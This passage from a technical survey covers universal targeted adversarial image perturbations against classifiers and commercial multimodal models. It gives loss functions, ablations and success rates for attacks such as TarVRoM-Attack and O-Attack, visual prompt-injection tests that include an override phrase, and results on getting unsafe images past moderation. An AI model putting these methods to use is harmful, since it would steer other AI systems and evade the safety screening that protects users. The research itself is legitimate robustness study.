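It also compares directions instead of positions. For each source image it computes how far the noise has moved the embedding, $d_x=f_I(x+\delta)-f_I(x)$. For the target phrase it computes the step from the source image's own label $y$ to the target, $d_t=f_T(t)-f_T(y)$, and it does the same for each contrasting phrase to get $d_1,\dots,d_M$. The loss is

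$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(d_x,d_t)}}{e^{\cos(d_x,d_t)}+\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{\cos(d_x,d_k)}} .$$

The subtraction removes whatever the practice photographs have in common. If they all have a slight blue tint, the tint affects both $f_I(x+\delta)$ and $f_I(x)$ and largely cancels, so the noise does not have to compensate for it. Without the subtraction, the noise would partly correct for a tint that the victim's images may lack.

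The researchers removed one component at a time and attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 32 steps. On ResNet models, the full method succeeded on 77.6% of images. Success fell to 66.8% without the subtraction, 20.4% without the contrasting phrases, and 2.4% without the random rotations, shifts and patches. So with only one surrogate, the attack depends heavily on measures that stop the noise from fitting that surrogate too closely.

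The default budget of 32 steps is twice what most recent attacks use. Halving it to 16 lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 classifiers from 96.3% to 71.1%. On ImageNet, the success rate for "hen" fell from about 67% to 30.4%, although "hen" was still among the top five labels for 68.0% of images. Ten volunteers who knew the field saw no noise in 64.5% of the images at 16 steps, but could usually see it at 32.

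Some targets are much harder to hit than others. At 32 steps, "labrador retriever" was the top label for only 23.0% of ImageNet images. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 93.6% for "bicycle" but 40.5% for "road". The paper attributes the low rates to models recognising some classes by colour or broad shading, which is hard to imitate with faint noise. ImageNet's many other dog breeds probably also lowered the labrador's rate, since the label was among the top five for 63.4% of images.

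The same "hen" pattern worked on public image search. The researchers uploaded 100 perturbed ImageNet photographs by hand, this time with a budget of 16 steps, and sorted the results into four groups:

- **Target category:** hens, including breeds and synonyms.
- **Target-like objects:** something else with the look of a hen, such as a plate with a hen pattern.
- **Similar classes:** other birds.
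- **Unrelated:** the original content, or anything else.

The headline rates, which count the first three groups as successes, were 84% on Baidu, 79% on JD, 68% on Taobao and 53% on Google. Counting only hens, the rate was above 40% on every service. The looser rule would count a sparrow as a success, but accidental matches cannot explain much of the result, because four rival methods scored between 6% and 23% under the same rule. These results cover only one target, hens, which were among the easier targets on ImageNet.

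### The same phrase on many encoders

Huang and colleagues kept the simple objective, without contrasting phrases, and relied on many surrogates. The targeted version of their X-Transfer attack maximises the similarity between the perturbed images and one target phrase, with a budget of 12 steps.

Computing gradients through 64 encoders in every round would be slow, so the method uses 16 at a time. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler with many machines has to split the plays between those that have paid well and those not yet tried much. Encoder $i$ gets the score

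$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average that is high when the noise still does badly on that encoder, $n_i$ counts how often the method has picked the encoder, and $n$ counts all picks so far. Each round uses the encoders with the highest scores. The noise therefore trains mostly against the encoders that resist it, while the second term brings back any that the method has neglected.

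In tests of the untargeted version, the size of the encoder pool mattered more than the rule for choosing from it. The average success rate was 48.4% with a single fixed encoder and 69.2% with a pool of 16, or 66.9% when encoders were picked from that pool at random. Using one encoder per round did about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.

Huang and colleagues tested ten target phrases, with a separate pattern for each. They took six from earlier work and wrote the other four. The phrases include "A great white shark flying over a bridge" and "I am going to destroy all of your belongings". For each dataset, they added the target phrase to the list of labels and counted a success when it was the closest label to the perturbed image. The results below are averages over the ten phrases and nine encoders outside the pool.

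| Encoders in the pool | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cars | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.9% | 50.1% | 44.2% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 56.0% | 54.4% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 80.4% |

Going from 16 to 32 encoders added about four points, and doubling the pool again added less than one. The ImageNet rate looks better than UnivIntruder's 30.4%, and at a smaller budget, but the tests differ. X-Transfer attacked CLIP-type encoders, which resemble its surrogates, while UnivIntruder attacked ordinary classifiers. The thousand ImageNet labels also include several close competitors to a hen but none to a flying shark.

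The attack did less well in a search test. With the target phrase as the query, the perturbed photograph ranked about 168th on average among 3,900 images, which is in the top 5% but far below the results most users would look at.

Chat models usually picked up the subject of a phrase but lost its wording. BLIP2 described a city skyline with the shark noise as a shark flying over a city. LLaVA described another skyline, with the noise for the threat about belongings, as a cityscape with luggage and bags. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between captions and target phrases with BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words. With the largest pool, the averages on MSCOCO were between 11 and 18 out of 100. Scores this low mean that captions seldom repeated the phrase itself, though Huang and colleagues regard them as a close match.

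### What each kind of target demands and allows

| Target | What the attacker needs | What the target can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | A classifier that has the label in its list | One entry from that list |
| Phrase | An image encoder with a matching text encoder; for UnivIntruder, also the names of the other classes | Anything the text encoder connects with visible features, including scenes that nobody has photographed |
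| Picture | An image encoder and one copy of the picture | A particular face, object or scene, with or without a name |

The report on UnivIntruder includes a direct comparison of words and pictures, because its loss also accepts image embeddings as targets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the name of a class did as well as 16 example photographs or better. On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, a single photograph per person beat the person's name, and four gave a success rate above 90%. CLIP has learned what hens look like in general, but a name tells it little about an individual face. (In the face test, the researchers also stretched the pattern to fit each face, so it was not quite one fixed pattern.)

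Lu and colleagues prefer pictures for a different reason. Their framework accepts any target image, which they argue gives a more realistic range of targets than X-Transfer's ten fixed texts. However, X-Transfer's objective accepts any phrase, and only the experiment was limited to ten.

Pictures are a poor way to make a chat model produce exact words. *VisInject* tried this with AnyAttack's public decoder, which has no built-in way to encode a phrase. The researchers first optimised an image until it led open chat models to produce a chosen phrase, such as a web address. They then used that image as the decoder's target and added the resulting noise to ordinary photographs, with a budget of 16 steps. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one given with the noise and one without, and the answers differed in 66.4% of pairs. Content related to the phrase appeared in 50 pairs (0.756%), and the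 exact or nearly exact phrase appeared in two.

This was a hard test because the optimised image looked nothing like the web photographs used to train the decoder. But the outcome fits how the decoder works, since it receives one short summary of the target picture, which can convey that the picture contains writing without preserving every letter.

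## Do commercial models read the target too?

To work on GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, a universal pattern has to succeed on unseen photographs and transfer to a closed model, whose encoder may not resemble any of the surrogates. Lu and colleagues describe their early 2026 work as the first systematic study of a universal targeted attack on closed models. They call their method MCRMO-Attack in the first version of the paper and TarVRoM-Attack later.

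It builds on two image-specific methods. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that perturbations that had failed on commercial models resembled uniform noise, with no clear details of the target. Its method, M-Attack, compares random crops of the source and target images instead of the whole images, and the paper's title reports over 90% success on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) observed that most attacks match only one summary vector per image and ignore the encoder's vectors for separate patches. Its method, FOA-Attack, matches both kinds of vector. It groups the target's patch vectors into a few clusters and pairs the perturbed image's patches with them.

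### Three problems with sharing a pattern

TarVRoM-Attack keeps FOA-Attack's matching but computes one pattern for 20 photographs at once. This causes three difficulties, and each part of the method addresses one.

The random crops become a problem when there are many source images, because the photograph, the crop of it and the crop of the target all change from one step to the next. If the target is a cat on a sofa, one crop may show the cat's face and the next only a cushion, so successive steps push the pattern in different directions. TarVRoM-Attack replaces the single target crop with four random ones. Averaging the gradient over $m$ independent crops leaves its expected value unchanged and divides its variance by $m$, so using four crops typically halves the random part. A fifth crop shows the area around the peak of the surrogate's attention map, which is likely to contain the main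 subject.

Matching patches is also less reliable. A shared pattern cannot rely on a shadow or other detail that only one photograph has. If the method forces every patch to match some part of the target, many of the matches will be spurious. TarVRoM-Attack therefore gives each patch a weight that depends on how well it can match. Let $z$ be the vector for a patch of the perturbed image and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ the cluster centres of the target. With the settings in the paper, the weight is

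$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r/0.2}},\qquad r=\max_k\cos(z,c_k).$$

A patch whose best similarity is 0.4 gets a weight of 0.88, one at 0 gets 0.5, and one at −0.4 gets 0.12. Patches with low weights have little influence on the pattern. A small extra term in the objective favours keeping patches close to their original vectors.

The third difficulty is the small number of source images. With only 20 of them, the result depends heavily on where the computation starts, and a pattern that starts from zeros tends to exploit peculiarities of those photographs. The researchers therefore compute a better starting pattern, once, from many targets:

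1. Begin with a pattern of zeros.
2. Draw 16 targets and a small set of source images for each.
3. Run five steps of the attack for every target, each time from the current starting pattern.
4. Average the 16 results and move the starting pattern a little toward that average.
5. Repeat from the second step, 125 times in all.

The attack on any particular target then starts from this pattern.

### Results on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude

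Lu and colleagues took 100 target images from MSCOCO. For each, they drew 20 seen and 30 unseen source images from a dataset made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The budget was 16/255 and the computation ran for 300 rounds. To score an attack, they had the commercial model caption both the perturbed image and the target. A judge model then rated the similarity of the two captions, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The Claude model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

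They ran the same test on five other methods. One was a plain universal attack, which adapts FOA-Attack's optimisation to Hirano and Takemoto's targeted universal objective.

| Method | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini 2.0, seen | Gemini 2.0, unseen | Claude, seen | Claude, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (image-specific) | 91.2% | 3.4% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack (image-specific) | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
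| AnyAttack | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| UnivIntruder | 15.0% | 17.9% | 15.0% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Plain universal attack | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

FOA-Attack was the strongest method on GPT-4o for the images it had been fitted to, and its patterns were almost useless on any others. The remaining 3.3% may be mostly coincidence, since the captions of two unrelated photographs will sometimes be similar. AnyAttack has nearly identical rates on seen and unseen images, as one would expect from a decoder that never receives the source image. (Lu and colleagues nevertheless list it among the image-specific methods.)

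On GPT-4o, TarVRoM-Attack's single pattern came within 7.5 points of FOA-Attack on seen images, although FOA-Attack used a separate pattern for each photograph. TarVRoM-Attack scored another 23.8 points lower on unseen images but kept most of its effectiveness.

Every method had a low success rate against Claude. Even FOA-Attack succeeded on only 18.0% of the images it was optimized on, so the main obstacle was probably transfer to Claude rather than the need to share one pattern across images. On seen images, TarVRoM-Attack did better against Claude than either image-specific method.

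The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. On unseen images, the average similarity on GPT-4o was only 0.27, even though most images passed. Even if every failed image had scored 0, the successful ones would have averaged only about 0.44. Some later studies require a score above 0.5. At most about 45% of the unseen images could have met that standard, and the true share was probably lower.

### What each part adds

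The researchers also added the parts one at a time, starting from the plain universal attack. These are the rates on unseen images:

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain universal attack | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| With several target crops | 46.7% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| With the attention-based crop as well | 51.0% | 48.0% | 11.7% |
| With patch weighting as well | 52.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
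| With the learned starting pattern as well | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the crops and the starting pattern. Patch weighting raised the rate on GPT-4o from 38.0% to 46.3% when it was the only addition, but once the crops were in place it added only one percentage point, and on Claude the rate fell. Patch weighting and the crops seem to solve much the same problem. More crops helped at first, but the rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.7% with eight random crops to 61.7% with 16.

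The learned starting pattern mattered most in short runs. After 50 rounds, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 54.7% of unseen images with it and 25.0% without it. Starting from a pattern of zeros gave 52.0% even after 300 rounds. Computing the starting pattern takes 125 × 16 × 5 = 10,000 rounds. If each target then needs 50 rounds instead of 300, the attacker saves as many rounds as that after about 40 targets.

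As the paper describes the procedure, both stages draw on the same pool of targets, so the starting pattern may have been made using the same targets it is later tested on. The benefit could be smaller for a new target.

### From two source images to twenty

The experiment that bears most directly on image independence varied the number of photographs used to compute the pattern.

| Seen images per target | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini 2.0, unseen | Claude, unseen |
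|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 40.0% | 12.8% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |

(The last figure for Claude differs from the 15.9% in the main comparison; the paper gives both.)

With two photographs, the pattern succeeds on nearly every seen image but only 9% of unseen ones, a gap of 86 points. With 20 photographs, the gap is about 24 points. The success rate on seen images falls as photographs are added because the pattern can no longer exploit details that only a few of them have.

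On GPT-4o, going from 10 to 20 photographs raised the success rate on unseen images by 19.4 points, to 61.7%. The rate was still climbing steeply, so this is unlikely to be the limit of the approach. Researchers who computed universal patterns for classifiers often used thousands of images. An attacker can easily collect more photographs, although each one adds to the computation.

### Naming the target or losing the original

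A caption can stop matching the photograph without matching the target. To check whether the models named the target, Lu and colleagues gave each target three keywords and counted how many appeared in the caption. These are the results on GPT-4o:

| Criterion | TarVRoM-Attack, unseen images | Plain universal attack, unseen images | FOA-Attack, seen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similarity above 0.3 | 61.7% | 38.0% | 93.0% |
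| At least one keyword | 52.0% | 37.5% | 84.1% |
| At least two keywords | 34.5% | 23.3% | 60.9% |
| All three keywords | 9.9% | 5.6% | 20.1% |

So GPT-4o mentioned something specific to the target in about half the cases, but rarely described it fully. Requiring all three keywords is a strict test, since an accurate caption can leave one out. Even on the images it was fitted to, FOA-Attack matched all three only 20.1% of the time. Still, the captions of at least 9.7% of the unseen images passed the similarity test without containing any of the keywords. Some of those captions may have used synonyms, and others may have shared only a general theme with the target.

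None of these criteria checks whether the caption still describes the original scene. A description of a cat in front of a market stall would pass the keyword test for "cat" even if the stall came from the source photograph.

*VisInject* measures the two effects separately, and its results look far worse for the attacker. The answers differed in 66.4% of pairs, but only 0.756% had content related to the attacker's phrase. However, the experiment was very different from the one by Lu and colleagues.

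| | TarVRoM-Attack | VisInject |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | Three commercial models | Four small open models |
| Source of the noise | A new computation for each target, on 20 photographs | One pass through AnyAttack's existing decoder |
| Target | A photograph | A phrase, first converted into an abstract-looking image |
| Success | A caption similar to the target's caption | An answer with content related to the phrase |

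The figures for TarVRoM-Attack and VisInject can both be right, because they measure different things. The TarVRoM-Attack figure is for how often a model reports roughly what a target photograph shows. VisInject's lower figure is for how often a model produces a phrase such as "visit www.example.com" after the phrase has passed through two conversions. The decoder in the second conversion is itself a weak attack on GPT-4o, succeeding about 6% of the time on the test above.

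Looking at the four models one by one changes the picture again:

| Model | Wording of the answer changed | Judge found a substantial change | Content related to the phrase | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% | 2,205 |

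A third of the pairs come from BLIP-2, whose answers never changed. In the other pairs, the noise changed more than 99% of the answers, and 1.1% had related content. The first column is a loose measure because it compares only the text of the two answers, so any rewording counts as a change. The judge model compared their meaning and rated 46.6% of all pairs as substantially changed. By that measure, changed answers outnumbered answers with related content by about 62 to 1, compared with 88 to 1 by the text comparison.

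VisInject suggests that BLIP-2's design may protect it, since the model compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing them to the language model. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues' universal noise badly damaged BLIP-2's captions at a smaller noise budget. VisInject also considers the simpler possibility that AnyAttack's decoder removes the part of the signal that would have affected BLIP-2.

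Of the 50 answers with related content, two contained the exact or nearly exact phrase, 17 contained something of the same kind, and 31 only touched on the theme. In one of the two strongest cases, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was given a screenshot of Python code and reported a web browser and the attacker's address. In a weaker case, with the target phrase "tell me your card number", DeepSeek-VL described a scanned shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. With the phrase "ignore previous instructions and say yes", the judge found a substantial change in 48.6% of pairs, but no answer had content related to the phrase.

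The researchers conclude that such injections cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would not be out of place, but this holds only for the clearer cases they collected. Of all 50 cases, 29 are on the four screenshots and documents and 21 are on the three ordinary photographs, or about seven per image in both groups.

They also tried the code screenshot on GPT-4o once, by hand. The model mentioned distortion in the image, transcribed the Python correctly and did not produce the address. A single trial gives little information about commercial models in general.

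### Why earlier attacks scored lower in later tests

AnyAttack and UnivIntruder both did much better in their original experiments than in the test by Lu and colleagues, partly because the original tasks were easier.

AnyAttack's main test was a search through captions from MSCOCO. The source photographs came from ImageNet, so the collection had no captions for them, and the noise only had to move the embedding closer to the target's captions than to those of other MSCOCO pictures. A chat model can describe anything in the image, including the original scene, so a partial shift toward the target may be enough to retrieve the target's captions but leave the chat model's description almost unchanged.

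A second retest supports this explanation. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the caption similarity exceeded 0.5, and AnyAttack succeeded on just 3.3% of images with LLaVA v1.6. LLaVA is an open model of a type that usually relies on a CLIP encoder, so the secrecy of commercial models cannot explain the low rate. The average similarity was only 0.087, so a more lenient threshold would not have made the attack successful.

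The original ImageNet test of UnivIntruder used classifiers, which must return one of a thousand labels. A pattern for "hen" succeeds if "hen" scores higher than the other 999 labels, even if the classifier is not very confident. For image search, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* also counts other birds and objects that looked like hens as successes in its headline rates.

Lu and colleagues tested how well attacks matched a particular photograph. UnivIntruder takes a text prompt as its target, while the methods it was compared with used the photograph itself. If the photograph shows a hen on a tractor in front of a barn, a pattern made for a short phrase may produce a caption that mentions the hen but scores poorly because it leaves out the tractor and the barn. Lu and colleagues also attribute UnivIntruder's weaker results to this loss of detail.

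The criteria are only part of the explanation. The retest also attacked different models and used half of UnivIntruder's default budget. In the original experiments, halving the budget cut the success rate for "hen" on ImageNet classifiers by more than half. No published experiment changes one of these factors at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### The models of 2026

Image-specific attacks still work on newer commercial models. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, computes a separate pattern for each source photograph. Earlier attacks compared images only at the surrogate's final layer. Nie and colleagues compared the layers of two CLIP encoders with those of two open chat models and found that some slightly earlier layers corresponded better than the final ones. O-Attack therefore matches the target at several late layers. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates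 during the computation and penalises patterns that work on some surrogates much better than on others.

They tested it on 1,000 source photographs with a budget of 16 steps:

| Model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 2.3% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 1.4% | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.7% | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 2.1% | 36.2% | 44.0% | 77.1% |

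These rates use the stricter threshold of 0.5, so they are not directly comparable with those of Lu and colleagues. Average similarity doesn't depend on a threshold, so it allows a rough comparison. On the images it was fitted to, FOA-Attack averaged 0.57 on GPT-4o and 0.38 on GPT 5.4, which suggests that the newer GPT model was harder to attack. But its average on Claude rose from 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.50 for Claude 4.6. The two studies used different images and may have prepared them differently, but a gap this large is a reason not to assume that the low Claude figures from early 2026 hold for later Claude models.

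O-Attack still worked with less noise. On six of the commercial models, its average success rate was 81.4% at 16 steps, 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of images with reasoning off and 70% with reasoning set to high.

The same study tested whether the attack could get unsafe images past a model that screens them. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Evading moderation is easier than making the model name a chosen target, because any description that sounds harmless will do.

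Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method covers parts of the source image and observes how a model's answers change, to estimate where noise will have the most effect. The highest rate came from probing the model under attack. When they probed an open model instead and never queried the commercial one, the best rate was 93%. The method depends on the source image more than most do, because it first maps the weak points of that image.

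There is much less evidence for universal patterns. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in an appendix, but the rates in their main text are all for the three older models. AnyAttack's noise does not depend on the source image, so its results in the last table also show how image-agnostic noise performs on models from 2026, and it almost never succeeded. But AnyAttack was already weak on GPT-4o, where TarVRoM-Attack succeeded ten times as often, so its failure on GPT 5.4 is little evidence of how a stronger universal attack would perform.

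No published work appears to have tested a universal targeted attack on the leading models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. O-Attack's success shows that noise computed on a few open CLIP encoders could still steer commercial models well into 2026. An attacker could try averaging O-Attack's objective over many photographs, much as the plain universal attack did with FOA-Attack's objective. On GPT-4o, that change alone lowered the success rate from 93.0% on the images FOA-Attack was fitted to, to 38.0% on unseen images. Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding drop on a newer model.

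## Does the perturbation carry the target on its own?

A universal pattern can't rely on the details of any one photograph, so most of what makes the model output the target has to come from the pattern. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argued that a universal pattern contains features of the target class, and that "images behave like noise" to it. A feature here is any property of an image that helps a classifier tell classes apart, such as a texture or an outline. On this account, a universal attack reverses the usual roles for the classifier, in which the photograph is the content and the perturbation is the noise.

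### Three lists of scores

A classifier gives every label a score, and researchers usually look only at the highest. Zhang and colleagues used the whole list of scores, which has 1,000 entries for an ImageNet classifier. They ran the photograph alone, the pattern alone, and the two added together through the classifier. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum followed those for the photograph and those for the pattern.

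The measure is the Pearson correlation, which divides the covariance of two lists by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}.$$

It equals the cosine similarity of the lists after each has had its own average subtracted. A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Here is an invented example with four labels:

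| Label | Photograph alone | Pattern alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Jeep | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sea lion | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Teapot | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with the sum | 0.13 | 0.98 | |

The scores for the sum follow the pattern's scores closely and have almost nothing to do with the photograph's, so the pattern dominates.

To check the measure, the researchers added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs and ran the sums through VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. In 445 cases, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time it was the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555, the sum got a label that neither photograph had, and the two correlations were closer together.

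### The sea lion pattern

For the main test, the researchers computed a universal pattern for the label "sea lion" on VGG-19, with a budget of 10 steps out of 255. The sum's scores followed the pattern's, and their correlation with the photograph's was close to 0. More examples are in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020). This one starts from a photograph of a lorikeet, a small parrot, and also uses VGG-19:

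| Added to the lorikeet photograph | Label of the sum (confidence) | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Lorikeet (99.98%) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Universal "sea lion" pattern | Sea lion (100%) | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Image-specific "sea lion" noise | Sea lion (8.4%) | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Universal untargeted pattern | Yorkshire terrier (6.2%) | 0.14 | 0.84 |
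| Image-specific untargeted noise | Macaw (50.1%) | 0.95 | −0.01 |

Random noise hardly affects the scores. In the main test, the photograph's scores before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 steps had a correlation of 0.91. That noise was much stronger than the universal pattern, so the pattern's effect comes from its arrangement rather than its strength.

For the correlation to reach 0.95, the pattern must determine much of the list besides the sea lion score, perhaps including the scores of similar animals. If the other 999 scores in the two lists were unrelated, the sea lion score would have to be nearly 140 standard deviations above them in both lists to produce a correlation that high.

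Image-specific noise changes the label, but the model's scores for the noise alone have little relation to its scores for the noise and photograph combined. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such noise forms features only in combination with its photograph. This fits a finding by Lu and colleagues that an image-specific cat pattern depended on a shadow in its source image.

The comparison is not quite even, though, because the universal pattern gave "sea lion" a confidence of 100%, while the image-specific noise only just made it the top label, at 8.4%. The two other examples, a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and a water tower on AlexNet, have the same imbalance, with the image-specific noise reaching 12.1% and 7.4%. A stronger image-specific attack might have moved the scores further from the photograph's. The evidence on perturbations is also limited to a handful of cases, because the researchers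 ran their large test only on pairs of photographs.

The pattern fails on some photographs. With the sea lion pattern added, VGG-19 still labelled one picture of a pineapple as a pineapple, with 99.93% confidence. The sum's correlation was 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the pattern. The pineapple photograph also easily dominated a photograph of a jeep when the researchers added the two together. An image therefore acts as "noise" only when its own features are weaker than the pattern's.

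### Practising on the wrong photographs

If photographs act only as noise added to the pattern, it should matter little which ones the attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by attacking ImageNet classifiers with patterns computed on three other datasets. COCO and VOC were made for object detection, and Places365 was made for scene recognition.

They replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that works on the scores directly. With $C_i$ for the score of label $i$ and $t$ for the target, the loss for one photograph is

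$$\mathcal{L}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}C_i(x+\delta)-C_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the strongest rival label's score minus the target's. The loss falls as the target's score rises relative to the rival's, until the target leads by κ, which the researchers set to 10. After that, the photograph stops influencing the pattern, so further updates are based on photographs where the attack is still weak.

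The researchers also let the gradient pass only through the target's score, so the pattern was trained to raise the score for "sea lion" but not to lower the scores for other classes. They thought lowering those scores would mix other classes into the pattern. In a test with sea lion as the target, this method had the highest targeted success rate on two of five classifiers. On the other three, a version that also lowered the other classes' scores did better, by as much as eight points on AlexNet.

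Each pattern took 1,000 rounds with 32 photographs per round. These are the targeted success rates on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes:

| Source images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
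| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The substitutes work almost as well as the original images. The biggest gap, seven points on VGG-19 with Places365, comes mostly from one target, "fig", for which the rate was 74.4% with ImageNet images, 51.6% with COCO and 24.3% with Places365. Without "fig", the gap is about one point.

It also mattered when there were few of them. On VGG-16, the researchers varied the number of source images:

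| Number of source images | From ImageNet | From Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

Ten photographs from ImageNet were enough to make a fairly good pattern, but ten from Places365 were almost useless. Part of the difference may be luck, since ten photographs is a very small sample. But the two collections became interchangeable only somewhere between 100 and 1,000 images. Individual photographs influence the pattern, and their peculiarities cancel out only when enough are used.

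The results with actual noise fit the theory poorly. The researchers also computed "sea lion" patterns for VGG-19 using plain white images and, separately, Gaussian noise. When added to photographs, the patterns from white images had a targeted success rate of 0.1%, and those from Gaussian noise had a rate of 0.0%.

The two patterns failed in different ways. VGG-19 labelled the white-background pattern, fed in alone, as a sea lion, and the pattern resembled the successful ones. But it had been optimised without photographs, whose features it would have had to override, and it failed when added to them. The noise-background pattern did not carry the target at all. VGG-19 labelled it as a zebra, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its stripes.

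A photograph therefore competes with the pattern. Its edges, textures and objects all raise the scores of other labels, and the pattern works only if it raises the target's score above them. The white-background result also shows that a pattern can fail as an attack even when the classifier recognises the target in the pattern alone.

### What people can see in the pattern

Park and colleagues asked whether the parts of a pattern that resemble the target are also the parts that affect the classifier. They worked mainly with ResNet-18, a small network they trained to sort ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. When they amplified the universal patterns made for this network, they could make out dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. They saw nothing recognisable when they amplified image-specific noise.

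The researchers cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each universal pattern and tested each square on its own. The squares with the highest targeted success rates were the ones that looked most like the target. Some patterns had a limit on their total length rather than on each value, so some of their squares were much fainter than others. The researchers scaled those squares to equal strength first, so brightness does not explain the result. They judged the resemblance by eye, so this part of the finding is less exact than the success rates.

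In patterns with a limit on each value, either blanking out the weakest squares or replacing them with copies of the strongest lowered the success rate. The weak squares seem to help in combination with the rest, even though they do little alone.

The next test shifted the noise horizontally or vertically while leaving the photograph in place. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, image-specific noise for the target "bird" succeeded 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Universal patterns became less effective but still worked on a fair share of images after larger shifts.

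Park and colleagues give an argument for why this should happen. A universal pattern should work on a photograph and also on the same photograph moved ten pixels to the right. If we then move that second image, noise included, ten pixels back to the left, the classifier should still output the target, because small shifts of a whole image rarely change its output. The result is the original photograph with the pattern ten pixels to the left of where it started, so the pattern should work in that position too.

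So a universal perturbation will tolerate some shifts whatever its pattern contains. The shift test is therefore weaker evidence for recognisable features than the test with squares. It still shows a difference from image-specific noise, which has to line up with particular pixels.

### Non-robust features

If universal patterns look more like their targets, one might expect them to hold more information about the target class as well. Park and colleagues found the opposite, using the idea of non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2019. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, restate the definition for a task with two classes. Let $y$ be 1 for a bird and −1 for anything else, and let a feature $f$ turn an image into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

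$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma\ge 0.$$

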